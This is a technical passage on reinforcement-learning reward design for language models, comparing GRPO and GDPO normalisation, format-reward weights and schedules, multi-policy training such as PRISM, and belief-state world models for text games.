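GRPO's normalisation also hides how much better one rollout is than another. In *GDPO*, NVIDIA researchers Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with two rollouts, each scored on two rewards of 0 or 1. If the first rollout earns neither reward and the second earns one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071. The advantages are the same if the second earns both. Liu and colleagues argue that earning both rewards should produce a stronger signal than earning one.

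Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization or GDPO, changes the order of the calculation:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by that reward's weight and add them up.
3. Subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation over the whole batch, which contains the groups for many prompts.

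The batch step stops the updates from growing as the developer adds rewards. In tests by Liu and colleagues, training without it occasionally failed to converge.

For the two-rollout example, the advantages before the batch step are:

| Total rewards of the two rollouts | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 | −1.4142 and 1.4142 |
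| 1 and 2 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 | −0.7071 and 0.7071 |

The example uses the sample standard deviation. With the population version, 0.7071 would become 1 and 1.4142 would become 2.

GDPO doesn't preserve every distinction between rollouts. If one of two rollouts is correct but invalid and the other is wrong but valid, each gets normalised values of 0.7071 for one reward and −0.7071 for the other, so at equal weights both end up with an advantage of zero. In one of the paper's examples, three rollouts score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. The paper says that GDPO would give them non-zero advantages, but the two sets of normalised values are opposites, so they cancel at equal weights.

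Separate normalisation can distinguish rollouts with the same total when the rewards have different spreads within the group, which is more common with continuous scores. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (2026) proved that GRPO distinguishes rollouts only by their totals when the rewards are summed before normalisation. They applied separate normalisation to three continuous scores for image captions and reported better results than with ordinary GRPO.

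### How GDPO changes the format weight

Liu and colleagues count how many distinct advantages each method can produce, and GDPO produces more. A higher count is only weak evidence that a method is better, since adding random noise to the rewards would also raise it. For a developer with one format check, it probably matters more that GDPO lets the reward weight affect comparisons between groups.

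Take a batch made up of the two groups from the start of this section, one with a rollout of each case and one with four wrong answers. With the population standard deviation throughout, the final advantages are:

| Rollout | GRPO, w = 0.1 | GDPO, w = 0.1 | GRPO, w = 1 | GDPO, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed group: correct, valid | 1.09 | 1.54 | 1.41 | 1.63 |
| Mixed group: correct, invalid | 0.90 | 1.26 | 0 | 0 |
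| Mixed group: wrong, valid | −0.90 | −1.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed group: wrong, invalid | −1.09 | −1.54 | −1.41 | −1.63 |
| All-wrong group: each valid rollout | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| All-wrong group: the invalid rollout | −1.73 | −0.24 | −1.73 | −1.41 |

The two methods give the same ranking and proportions within the mixed group but differ in the all-wrong group. At w = 0.1, GRPO suppresses the invalid rollout in the all-wrong group more strongly than any rollout in the mixed group, whereas GDPO barely suppresses it.

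If every answer in the batch were wrong, the batch step would divide by a standard deviation proportional to w, and the weight would cancel again. GDPO should therefore train the format at full strength while the model gets nothing right, and shift towards accuracy as correct answers appear. This useful property follows from the formulas, but no experiment here isolates it.

GDPO also changes the balance within a group. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that it in effect divides each reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation on the prompt. Relative to accuracy, the format weight becomes

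w × (standard deviation of accuracy) / (standard deviation of format)

In a group of 16 with eight correct answers and one invalid output, the standard deviations of the correctness and format rewards are 0.5 and 0.24, so format counts about twice as much as the developer specified. In groups of four with rewards of 0 or 1, the effect is at most about 15%. Olaleye and colleagues conclude that the reweighting matters mainly for continuous rewards. NVIDIA's main test of format used a continuous reward.

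### The tool-calling experiment

Liu and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B on 4,000 examples from three tool-calling datasets. Each output had to contain reasoning in think tags, followed by a tool call, a reply to the user, or both, each in its own tags. The format reward was 1 if all the required fields appeared in the right order and 0 otherwise.

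The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and compared the model's calls with the reference calls on tool names, parameter names and parameter values. If the reference is one call with two parameters, a call with the right tool and parameter names but one wrong value scores three of the four available points, which the formula converts to a reward of 1.5.

Training lasted 100 steps, with four rollouts per question. The researchers repeated each run five times and tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard tool-calling benchmark. The averages were:

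| Model and method | Average accuracy | Valid format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B before training | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO scored higher on both measures at both model sizes, but most of the improvement over the starting model came from the training that the two methods share. At 3B, the methods differed by only 0.6 points in valid format. GDPO's runs also varied more in how long they took to learn the format.

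The two rewards have different ranges, which complicates the comparison between GRPO and GDPO. Under GRPO, going from a completely wrong call to a perfect one raises the total by 6, while fixing the format raises it by 1. This is like giving format a weight of about 0.17 if both rewards ran from 0 to 1. GDPO puts the rewards on a common scale before adding them, so the format weight becomes roughly 1. Some of GDPO's advantage, particularly in valid format, may therefore come from this larger effective weight. Running GRPO with correctness rescaled to between 0 and 1 would test this inference.

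A separate comparison fits this explanation. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained models on multiple-choice science questions with format and correctness rewards that were each either 0 or 1. GDPO and GRPO with a summed reward performed almost equally well on two Qwen2.5 models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the 1.5B model gave valid outputs 76.6% of the time and had 29.0% accuracy with GDPO, compared with 77.5% and 27.9% with the summed reward.

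GDPO did better with a third model, a 1.5B version of DeepSeek-R1 that wrote no valid outputs when tested before training. Its validity on GPQA reached 26.3%, compared with 17.0% for the summed reward, but its accuracy was about a point lower. Different reward scales can't explain that difference.

On tool calls, where the correctness reward again ranged from −3 to 3, Liang and colleagues found a much larger difference than NVIDIA had. A 3B model's outputs were valid 93.8% of the time after GDPO and 64.4% after GRPO with summed rewards. When the benchmark's own checker ignored faults in the surrounding tags, accuracy was 52.1% after GDPO and 51.3% after GRPO, so nearly all the benefit was in format. The exact size of the validity gap is uncertain because one of the published scores used to calculate the 64.4% average is inconsistent with it.

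### Dropping the division by the standard deviation

A simpler way to keep w from cancelling is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. In the all-wrong group, each valid rollout then has an advantage of 0.25w and the invalid one has an advantage of −0.75w, so a weight of 0.1 has a tenth of the effect of a weight of 1.

When Liu and colleagues tried this on the 1.5B model, it never learned the format. Its correctness reward during training rose about as high as under GDPO and higher than under ordinary GRPO, but on the benchmark none of its outputs had a valid format. Accuracy was still 29.26%, so the benchmark could evidently parse tool calls in malformed outputs.

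The ranges of the rewards may also explain part of this failure. For example, one group might have four equally good calls and one invalid output, while another has two perfect calls and two completely wrong ones, all four in the same format. Without the division, the invalid output gets −0.75 and each wrong call gets −3. With the division, they get −1.73 and −1. Removing the division therefore makes the push towards valid format about seven times weaker relative to correctness.

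A weak push toward valid format would slow learning, but it wouldn't by itself reduce validity from 4.74% to zero. Perhaps most of the good calls early in training appeared in invalid outputs, because about 95% of outputs were invalid, and reinforcing those calls also reinforced their layout. The experiment doesn't test either explanation, but it does show that a developer who removes the division should check the ranges of the rewards first, because the weights then apply without rescaling.

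In both Wang's and NVIDIA's experiments, removing the division weakened a reward that was small compared with the main one. This rescued Wang's runs because the agents did better without the small reward, but it ruined NVIDIA's because the model needed that reward to learn the format.

Other arguments for removing the division concern noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation makes updates noisier on prompts where the rewards hardly vary. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), leaving out the division improved results when a learned reward model gave noisy scores, but made little difference on maths problems with exact rewards of 0 or 1. A format check is also exact, so noise is a weaker reason to drop the division than the effect on w.

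### Several correlated rewards

Verma reports a clear failure of separate normalisation. The method, also called GDPO but different from NVIDIA's, normalised the five parts of the search agent's reward separately. This was meant to distinguish an accurate but poorly grounded answer from a well-grounded but inaccurate one when both had the same total reward.

None of the four versions beat the agent trained on a single gated reward. The plain version failed, and the second became unstable and crashed. The third ran out of memory at about step 213 without having learned anything, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250.

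Verma argues that weight updates based on separate scores partly cancel because the rewards are correlated. An agent that searches well tends to have better answers and better grounding but also higher costs. This explains the cancellation between cost and the other rewards, since cost counts against the agent, but not any between F1 and grounding, because rewards that rise together reinforce each other when added.

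Dilution, which Verma also mentions, seems more likely. Normalising gives each side reward the same spread as F1, even if that reward was meant to be minor. With five uncorrelated rewards and equal weights, F1 would account for a fifth of the variance in the total. Separate normalisation also restores the influence of the side rewards in groups where every answer is wrong, which the gate had removed.

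Two of the four runs ended in technical failures and the versions differed in more than their normalisation, which weakens Verma's claim that this is a clean negative result. Verma also doesn't mention a batch step, without which NVIDIA's method was sometimes unstable. The result is a good reason not to normalise many side rewards at equal weights, but it is weaker evidence about a single format check.

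Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct for correlation directly by transforming the normalised rewards so that they are uncorrelated across the batch, then applying the weights. On tool calls with three or four rewards, their method reached a higher training reward than NVIDIA's GDPO in all ten paired runs, but its accuracy on new problems was slightly lower. With two rewards, even its training reward was lower than GDPO's.

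It can also reverse the format reward. With an accuracy weight of 1 and a format weight w below 1, the method gives format a negative weight whenever the correlation between the two rewards exceeds

2w / (1 + w²)

The threshold for the correlation between the two rewards is 0.55 when w = 0.3 and 0.20 when w = 0.1. A strict extractor can easily reach either threshold, because only valid outputs can earn the accuracy reward. If half of all outputs are valid and half of the valid ones are correct, the correlation is 0.58. In a maths experiment where the two rewards were almost identical, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training.

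### Training a separate policy for each reward

All these methods combine the rewards or their advantages into one number before updating the model. Liang and colleagues propose keeping them apart. Their method, PRISM, trains one positive policy for each reward and one negative policy that learns to produce outputs that fail on any of them. When the model writes, the method combines the policies' scores for each possible next token. With two rewards, the combined score is

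α₁ × (accuracy policy) + α₂ × (format policy) − γ × (negative policy)

where α₁ + α₂ − γ = 1. A token becomes more likely if the positive policies favour it and less likely if the negative policy does.

The policies share one language model and differ only in a short learned prefix placed before the text. Each positive policy learns from the normalised advantages for its own reward. The weights apply to the token scores, so the policy's training formula contains no weight that could cancel. Training a positive policy updates both the shared model and that policy's prefix. The negative policy updates only its own prefix, so that training on failures doesn't alter the shared model.

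On tool calls, PRISM produced valid format 95.2% of the time and GDPO 93.8%. PRISM also scored higher on the benchmark's own accuracy measure, 53.5% to 52.1%, but GDPO was 0.2 points ahead on a stricter one. Replacing the separate positive policies with a shared one lowered validity by 1.2 points and strict accuracy by 1.8, so keeping the rewards apart seems to help a little.

The gains on science questions were less even. For the small DeepSeek model, validity on GPQA rose to 81.3%, about three times GDPO's, and accuracy was nearly 5 points higher. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper reports an overall lead of 8.0 points over GDPO, but it averages one of PRISM's scores differently from the others. Averaging them all the same way reduces the lead to about 2.6 points.

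A developer can also change the weights after training. In a test with a third reward for longer reasoning, validity was highest (98.1%) when the format policy had the largest weight, and accuracy was highest (31.5%) when the accuracy policy did. When a user asked to buy cinema tickets, the format-heavy setting produced a well-formed call to a tool that looks up showtimes.

The extra computation continues for as long as the model is in use. With two rewards, every token requires three parallel calculations instead of one. On eight large processors, this raised the time per response only from 2.01 to 2.04 seconds, but the amount of computation grows with the number of policies. That may be worthwhile for goals that users want to balance differently, such as helpfulness and safety, but it is hard to justify for a pair of tags that the model can learn early in training and then produce every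 time.

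## Choosing the weights and when to change them

A developer who doesn't train a separate policy for each reward has to pick the format weight before training starts. Published papers are the obvious source for a value, but they express weights in several ways, so the numbers need converting first.

### Putting published weights on one scale

For rewards that don't run from 0 to 1, the format weight is

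w = (range of the format reward) / (range of the accuracy reward)

where the range is the highest possible value minus the lowest. The maximum alone isn't enough, because a constant added to either reward makes no difference under GRPO. For the tool-calling rewards in the previous section, with ranges of 1 and 6, the formula gives about 0.17.

Some papers instead divide a total of 1 between the two rewards, with 1 − λ for accuracy and λ for format. Then

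w = λ / (1 − λ)

Setting λ to 0.2 gives a weight w of 0.25, while 0.4 gives 0.67, 0.5 gives 1 and 0.8 gives 4. Raising λ by a fixed amount therefore doesn't raise w by a fixed amount, and any λ above 0.5 makes valid format worth more than a correct answer.

Two papers show both styles. *ReasonXL* (Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to reason in German, Italian, Spanish or French instead of English. It gave 1 for a correct answer and up to 0.1 for format, plus rewards for using the right language and not repeating text. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) trained models to predict how different groups of people answer survey questions. Closeness to the groups' answers counted for 0.85 of the reward and format for 0.15. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA took the −3 to 3 range for tool calls from *ToolRL* (2025).

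| Work | Year | Range of accuracy reward | Range of format reward | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *ToolRL* | 2025 | 6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Liu and colleagues, tool calls with GRPO | 2026 | 6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | 2026 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Srewa and colleagues | 2026 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| *Mental-R1*, for a label with a weight of 1 | 2026 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
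| *PrAg-PO* | 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fact that a setting was published isn't evidence that it's the best one. Gurgurov and colleagues say they didn't tune their reward weights exhaustively. The ranges from ToolRL also appear in *ToolSample* (2025) and *SAW* (2026), so 0.17 is popular for tool calls because later projects copied one choice.

The right weight also depends on the starting model. Gurgurov and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 2.5 million examples per language before reinforcement learning, so the models had little left to learn from the format reward. In the survey experiments by Srewa and colleagues, a weight of 0.18 didn't always maintain the format. On one set of international questions, the smallest model's alignment score rose from 0.730 to 0.824 during reinforcement learning, while its format score fell from 0.933 to 0.896. A larger weight might have prevented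 this, but they used the same one throughout.

### A search agent with and without a format reward

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) give the broadest comparison of training with and without a format reward, in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*. They trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with a search engine. The model reasons in one pair of tags, writes a query in another, reads the results that the search engine inserts, and repeats this until it answers. The format check requires these tagged blocks to be in the right order with only white space between them. An output with no search can still pass.

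The reward has four cases:

| | Valid format | Invalid format |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Wrong answer | λ | 0 |

This is a weighted sum, since a correct answer adds 1 − λ and valid format independently adds λ. Jin and colleagues tried λ at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which correspond to weights of 0.25, 0.67, 1.5 and 4 on format relative to correctness. They kept the best λ for each model size, which was 0.2 for the 3B and 14B models and 0.4 for the 7B models, so all the chosen weights are below 1. They didn't try any weights near 0.1.

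Jin and colleagues describe the effect of λ in detail for one case, the 7B base model trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). A small λ was ineffective. A larger one made training converge faster, but a very large one lowered final performance, which they attribute to overfitting to the format reward. The KL penalty for moving away from the starting model may also contribute. At λ = 0.8, a correct answer adds only 0.2 to the reward, so the penalty is five times as large relative to the accuracy reward as it would be without a format reward.

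The main experiment covered three model sizes, base and instruction-tuned versions, and both PPO and GRPO, for twelve comparisons in total. Each score is the share of answers that were exactly right, averaged over seven question-answering datasets.

| Model | Algorithm | Accuracy reward only | With format reward | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | PPO | 30.3% | 38.9% | +8.6 |
| 3B base | GRPO | 31.2% | 38.2% | +7.0 |
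| 3B instruction-tuned | PPO | 32.5% | 33.4% | +0.9 |
| 3B instruction-tuned | GRPO | 33.6% | 31.9% | −1.7 |
| 7B base | PPO | 43.1% | 43.4% | +0.3 |
| 7B base | GRPO | 35.0% | 42.0% | +7.0 |
| 7B instruction-tuned | PPO | 38.5% | 37.0% | −1.5 |
| 7B instruction-tuned | GRPO | 39.6% | 37.8% | −1.8 |
| 14B base | PPO | 47.9% | 45.9% | −2.0 |
| 14B base | GRPO | 46.2% | 49.1% | +2.9 |
| 14B instruction-tuned | PPO | 43.3% | 45.6% | +2.3 |
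| 14B instruction-tuned | GRPO | 44.6% | 47.1% | +2.5 |

In Jin and colleagues' experiments, adding a format reward raised scores by a mean of about 4 points for base models and 0.1 for instruction-tuned ones. Four of the twelve averages fell, three of them for instruction-tuned models, so the evidence is weaker for their claim that the reward "consistently improves final model performance" than for their claim that it particularly helps base models. They attribute the difference to base models' weaker ability to follow instructions for calling the search engine. This fits the earlier argument that a format reward helps most when the starting model seldom produces the format.

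Adding the format reward raised the scores of the 3B base model trained with PPO by about 2 points on the three datasets of simple factual questions and by about 13 on the four whose questions combine several facts. A model usually has to search more than once to combine several facts, so it has to get the format right several times in a row.

Some of the smaller changes are probably noise. One of the seven datasets, Bamboogle, has only 125 questions, so nine more right answers on it raise the overall average by a point. The design also slightly favours the format reward, because Jin and colleagues picked its weight from four candidates, while the runs with only the accuracy reward had no weight to tune. This makes the four drops in score more notable. But the base and instruction-tuned versions of each size shared a weight. Both 7B instruction-tuned runs used 0.67 and got worse, while both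 14B ones used 0.25 and improved, so a smaller weight might have suited the 7B model better.

The detailed sweep is little help in choosing the best weight because it used the 7B base model with PPO, where even the chosen weight beat no format reward by only 0.3 points. It can still show that a large weight does harm. There is also some doubt about which weight produced that score, since the paper gives λ as 0.4 in one experiment and 0.2 in another but lists identical results for this model.

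In another test with λ at 0.2, GRPO failed on a 7B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model averaged 10.0% with GRPO and 34.4% with PPO. It had trouble starting to call the search engine, and the format reward evidently wasn't enough to change that.

### What a length reward shows about weights

Liu and colleagues tested a fuller range of weights for a different side reward. They trained a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 on competition maths, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for an output of at most 4,000 tokens. A length reward differs from a format reward because long reasoning often helps a model find the answer, while tags rarely make much difference. But the experiment still tests whether giving the length reward a smaller weight makes training prioritise accuracy.

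They lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. They also tried a correctness gate, which pays the length reward only if the answer is right. The results on AIME with GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, were:

| Length weight | Accuracy | Over-long outputs | Accuracy with gate | Over-long outputs with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
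| 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Before training, the model answered correctly 55.4% of the time, and 85.6% of its outputs were over-long. Without the gate, lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed little, and none of the four weights brought accuracy back to its starting level. At a weight of 1, adding the gate raised accuracy by 4.6 points but also increased the share of over-long outputs from 0.2% to 12.3%.

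Under ordinary GRPO, the same changes in weight had a similarly small effect on length. The share of outputs that were too long was 2.1% at a weight of 1, 2.3% at 0.5 and 4.9% at 0.25. Normalisation cancels the weight in some groups, but that can't fully explain the small effect, since GDPO largely avoids this problem.

A simple calculation suggests another reason. With GRPO and a weight of 1, accuracy on AIME fell by 5.2 points, from 55.4% to 50.2%, while the share of outputs within the limit rose by 83.5 points. Giving up that much accuracy for that much compliance raises the average reward whenever the weight is above

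0.052 / 0.835 = 0.06

All four weights were far above this break-even point, so they all favoured short outputs. The calculation is rough, because the training problems weren't from AIME and GRPO doesn't maximise the average reward exactly. But it shows why a developer can halve a weight and see no difference. If the halved weight is still far above the break-even point, training pushes the model nearly all the way towards short outputs, as it did before.

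The same reasoning applies to format. If a structure lowers accuracy by one point and raises validity by 40 points, the break-even weight is 0.025. Weights of 0.1 and 1 are both above this, so they should lead to similar behaviour in the end, though perhaps at different speeds.

The result for the gate is harder to transfer because, unlike a short wrong answer, a wrong answer in a valid format can still teach the model something useful.

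### Format first, accuracy later

Models usually learn a format before they get much better at the task, so a developer might give more weight to format at first and to accuracy later. The experiments on this idea differ in how abruptly the weights change.

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, made the sharpest change in weights. They trained 7B and 8B models to use a search engine in two stages. The first stage used 350 questions, and an output earned 0.5 for valid format and 0.5 for searching at least once, but nothing for a correct answer. The second stage used 8,148 questions and rewarded the answer with an F1 score from 0 to 1. Valid format no longer earned a bonus, but an output with invalid format lost 2 points.

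Format remained very important in the second stage, even without the bonus. The penalty was equivalent to a weight of 2, so a perfect answer in an invalid format scored −1, below a completely wrong answer in a valid one. *SimpleRL-Zoo* found that even a milder penalty could make training collapse. A strict penalty is probably safer once an earlier stage has taught the format, because few correct answers then break it.

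Song and colleagues report that when they skipped the first stage, the Llama model stopped searching and answered every question directly. They give no scores for this run. The run also doesn't isolate the effect of the format reward, because skipping the stage also removed the reward for searching, which addresses the failure more directly.

The follow-up, *R1-Searcher++* (2025), replaced the first stage with a supervised warm start. Removing the warm start lowered performance and made the model search more often. A developer can therefore teach format first with examples instead of a format reward.

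### A sudden change and a gradual one

*ToolRL* compares a sudden change in weight with a gradual one. It used largely the same training data, models and benchmark as the later NVIDIA experiments. The original reward gave format a fixed weight of 0.17. A second version reduced the correctness range to between −1 and 1, so both rewards had a maximum of 1. The format reward still had half the range of the correctness reward, or a weight of 0.5.

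The two-stage version used a weight of 0.5 for the first 30 steps, during which the format reward usually rose fastest, and then dropped to 0.08. In the gradual version, the weight fell throughout training according to

w = (2 − p) / (2 + p)

where p is the fraction of training completed. It started at 1 and ended at 0.33.

| Version | Format weight | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
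| Original | 0.17 | 46.2% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
| Equal maximum | 0.5 | 39.5% | 51.8% | 42.5% |
| Two-stage | 0.5, then 0.08 | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.3% |
| Gradual | 1, falling to 0.33 | 45.7% | 53.8% | 46.9% |

*ToolRL* concludes that gradual changes to the weights help and abrupt ones may disrupt training. The gradual version beat the original on two of the three models, by 0.8 and 2.8 points, and was 0.5 points behind on the third. The two-stage version scored lowest on all three.

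But the versions differ in their weights as well as their timing. The two-stage version ended at 0.08 and the gradual one at 0.33, and no run held the weight at either value throughout. The poor two-stage results could therefore come from the low final weight. Among the fixed weights, 0.5 did worse than 0.17, which suggests that a large weight hurts. Yet the gradual version, whose weight averaged about 0.62 over the run, beat the fixed 0.5 on all three models, so either the timing matters or much of the variation is chance.

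The differences between schedules could well be due to chance. Liu and colleagues followed the original recipe closely and averaged 30.2% for the 1.5B model and 39.2% for the 3B model over five runs, far below the 46.2% and 53.0% in the table, even though the two teams' scores for the untrained models agree to within two points. If following the same recipe can change the result by 14 to 16 points, differences of one to three points between schedules are weak evidence that one is better.

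With the 1.5B model, all four versions scored about 78% on tests that compare the structure of a tool call with a reference. They differed much more in recognising when none of the available tools was suitable: the original scored 56.4% and the gradual version 57.2%, but the equal-maximum version scored 16.4% and the two-stage version 10.6%. The settings that looked worse overall did so mainly because their models called a tool when they shouldn't have. A better format score wouldn't reveal that problem, and it isn't clear why the weight would cause it.

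Schedules can also apply to other parts of the reward. According to *MATCH* (2026), Tool-Zero changes how strictly it grades the correctness of tool calls as training proceeds. *ToolRL* tested a reward for longer reasoning whose target length grew during training. The 1.5B model scored 28.5% with this reward, 33.2% with a fixed target length, and 46.2% with no length reward.

### Removing the reward once the format is learned

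The remaining option is to drop the format reward when nearly every output is valid. None of these experiments tests this by continuing the same run with and without the format reward.

In theory, removing the format reward should make little immediate difference, since it has already stopped affecting training by then. The reward matters again only if invalid outputs reappear, which is when it is most useful. When Song and colleagues trained their base model without a KL penalty, it occasionally produced nonsense late in training. A strict extractor gives some protection against this, but only for the structure it reads.

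A simple format reward takes almost no computing time, so removing it usually gains little. Removing it makes more sense if the reward is graded and the model can keep increasing it, or if the format was only a temporary aid that the final system doesn't need.

Gradually reducing the format reward's weight to zero may not have a gradual effect under GRPO, because the weight cancels out in groups whose responses differ only in format. A developer who wants the reward's influence to fade smoothly needs GDPO or another method in which the weight keeps its effect.

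### A procedure for choosing a weight

There are too few published comparisons, and their results are too noisy, to identify weights that work in every case, but they do support a starting point and a way to test it.

1. Measure the starting validity rate with the prompt and extractor that training will use. If most outputs are already valid, make a run without a format reward the default, and require the format reward to beat it.

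2. Start with a weight of about 0.2. The better of the two fixed weights in *ToolRL* and two of the three that Jin and colleagues selected are close to this. By the bound given earlier, it also limits the accuracy that the best policy can lose to 20 points, and usually to far less.

3. Compare weights that are far apart, such as 0, 0.2 and 1. Testing 0.2 against 0.25 is unlikely to show anything. Keep the starting model, data, extractor and number of steps the same, and express every setting as w so that a change in the accuracy range doesn't alter the weight by accident.

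4. Repeat each run with different random seeds. Suppose that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With three runs per weight, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/3), or about 1.2 points, so a lead of one point means very little.

5. Choose the weight on validation questions and save the test questions for the end. Among the weights that give enough valid outputs, prefer the one with the highest accuracy, and take the smaller weight if the results are too close to separate.

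6. If the format reward lowers accuracy, calculate the break-even weight before trying a slightly smaller one. For example, training without the reward might give 62% accuracy and 70% validity, and training with it 60% and 98%. The break-even weight is 0.02 / 0.28, or about 0.07. Reducing the weight from 0.2 to 0.1 probably won't recover the accuracy. The developer can go below 0.07, simplify the format, or accept the loss because valid output is worth it.

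7. Add a schedule only if a constant weight has a visible problem, such as a format that the model learns quickly followed by falling accuracy. Compare the schedule with constant runs at both its first and last weights, so that a better final weight doesn't pass for better timing. To test removal, copy a checkpoint at which nearly every output is valid and continue training it twice from the same point, once with the reward and once without.

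## Making the intermediate structure carry information

A well-chosen format weight can produce valid outputs and accurate answers without making the structure useful. For example, the check on named reasoning stages described earlier would pass an output with the word "none" in all five stages.

Suppose a model can solve the pen problem without writing anything down. It could write "150 / 12 = 12.5, so 13" or "This needs some thought" between the think tags, then answer 13 either way. Both outputs are valid and correct, so they get the same score under every rule for combining the checks, and training does not favor the informative one.

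The intermediate stages can carry little information because the model still sees the whole prompt when it writes the answer. On harder problems, the accuracy reward does favour useful intermediate text, because the model needs to work through the steps. But text can be useful without matching its label. For example, a model could do all its reasoning in the first of five stages and fill the other four with padding.

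A developer can make the intermediate structure carry information by showing only that structure to the step that produces the answer, or by rewarding the structure's content directly.

### A predictor that sees only the state

Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Belief States for World Models*, took the first approach with text adventure games. The player types an action, such as "open fridge", and the game describes what the player now sees. Each description covers only part of the game world, so predicting the next one requires information from earlier ones. The model summarises that history as a belief state, which is a JSON list of facts:

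```
[{"predicate": "at", "arguments": ["P", "kitchen"]},
 {"predicate": "at", "arguments": ["fridge", "kitchen"]},
 {"predicate": "closed", "arguments": ["fridge"]}]
```

Here P is the player. One language model does three jobs in separate calls:

1. It reads the history and writes the current state.
2. It reads that state and the player's action, and writes the next state.
3. It reads the next state and the action, and writes the description that the player will see.

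If the action is "open fridge", the second call should change "closed" to "open", and the third should describe the fridge opening. Neither call receives the history. The first call doesn't receive the action, so it can't write the predicted description into the state and has to record whatever might matter for any action the player could take.

Under this arrangement, accurate predictions are evidence about what the state contains. Suppose two histories lead to the same state, but the fridge contains milk in one and is empty in the other. The descriptions after "open fridge" should differ, but the predictor receives the same input in both cases, so it must get at least one wrong. If the predictions are right for every history and action, then histories that require different predictions must have different states. The state therefore contains everything in the history needed to predict the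 next description, which makes it what statisticians call a sufficient summary.

The argument works when each history produces one state. Gao and colleagues also apply it to states that the model samples at random, where it has a gap. Suppose the next room is dark 30% of the time after one history and 60% of the time after another. The model could write "dark" into the state at those two rates, and the predictor could copy it. The predictions would have exactly the right frequencies, but a state containing "dark" wouldn't show which history it came from. A result in the paper's appendix avoids this problem by measuring the prediction error for each sampled state separately. The relevant information missing from the state then can't exceed the average error. In the tests, the model always chose the most probable token, so each history produced one state.

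None of this holds if the predictor has direct access to the history. The model can then write the same text for every state and still predict perfectly from the history, even though the state contains no information. An ordinary model that writes a think block and then an answer has the same problem, because the prompt is still in its context when it writes the answer.

Standard GRPO trains on one continuous text, so the history would stay in context for the later steps. Gao and colleagues therefore sampled a tree of separate calls. They sampled four states from each history, four next states from each state, and four descriptions from each next state, for a total of 64 predictions per history. A state's reward was the average over its branches, and GRPO compared only outputs with the same input.

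### Discounting invalid states

The main reward was an F1 score comparing the facts in the predicted description with those in the real one. The format check required a JSON list in which every fact had exactly the two fields shown above, with no duplicates and no argument longer than a few words. If any state along a branch failed the check, the prediction score was halved.

This is the earlier discount rule with w at 0.5, so a worthless prediction scores 0 whether or not its states are valid. An added bonus of 0.5 for valid format would have rewarded a well-formed but empty state even when the prediction was worthless, which the discount was meant to prevent.

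The full reward is less strict than this, because valid states could also earn three extra rewards, each with a weight of 0.1:

- **Support:** the facts in the predicted description also appear in the state.
- **Deduplication:** the facts in the state don't repeat or contradict one another.
- **Ablation:** removing a fact from the state makes the prediction worse.

The first two rewards can be given for a wrong prediction. A list of distinct but irrelevant facts receives 0.1 for avoiding repetition, and a state that agrees with a wrong description receives the support reward. The ablation reward is the most direct test of whether the predictor uses the state's contents. The researchers applied it only late in training and with a small weight, since a fact that doesn't matter for the current action may matter for a later one.

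### Results against the leaky version

For comparison, Gao and colleagues trained a leaky model that wrote the state, the next state and the description in one output, with the history in its context. They scored each state against the game's record of the facts needed for the next description. The table shows F1 scores on the most complex descriptions, which required at least 4 facts in the game TextWorld and at least 30 in ScienceWorld.

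| Game and model size | Prediction, leaky | Prediction, strict | State, leaky | State, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld, 0.5B | 0.402 | 0.397 | 0.170 | 0.221 |
| TextWorld, 4B | 0.633 | 0.614 | 0.271 | 0.329 |
| TextWorld, 32B | 0.693 | 0.706 | 0.425 | 0.531 |
| ScienceWorld, 0.5B | 0.167 | 0.200 | 0.070 | 0.102 |
| ScienceWorld, 4B | 0.356 | 0.728 | 0.365 | 0.574 |
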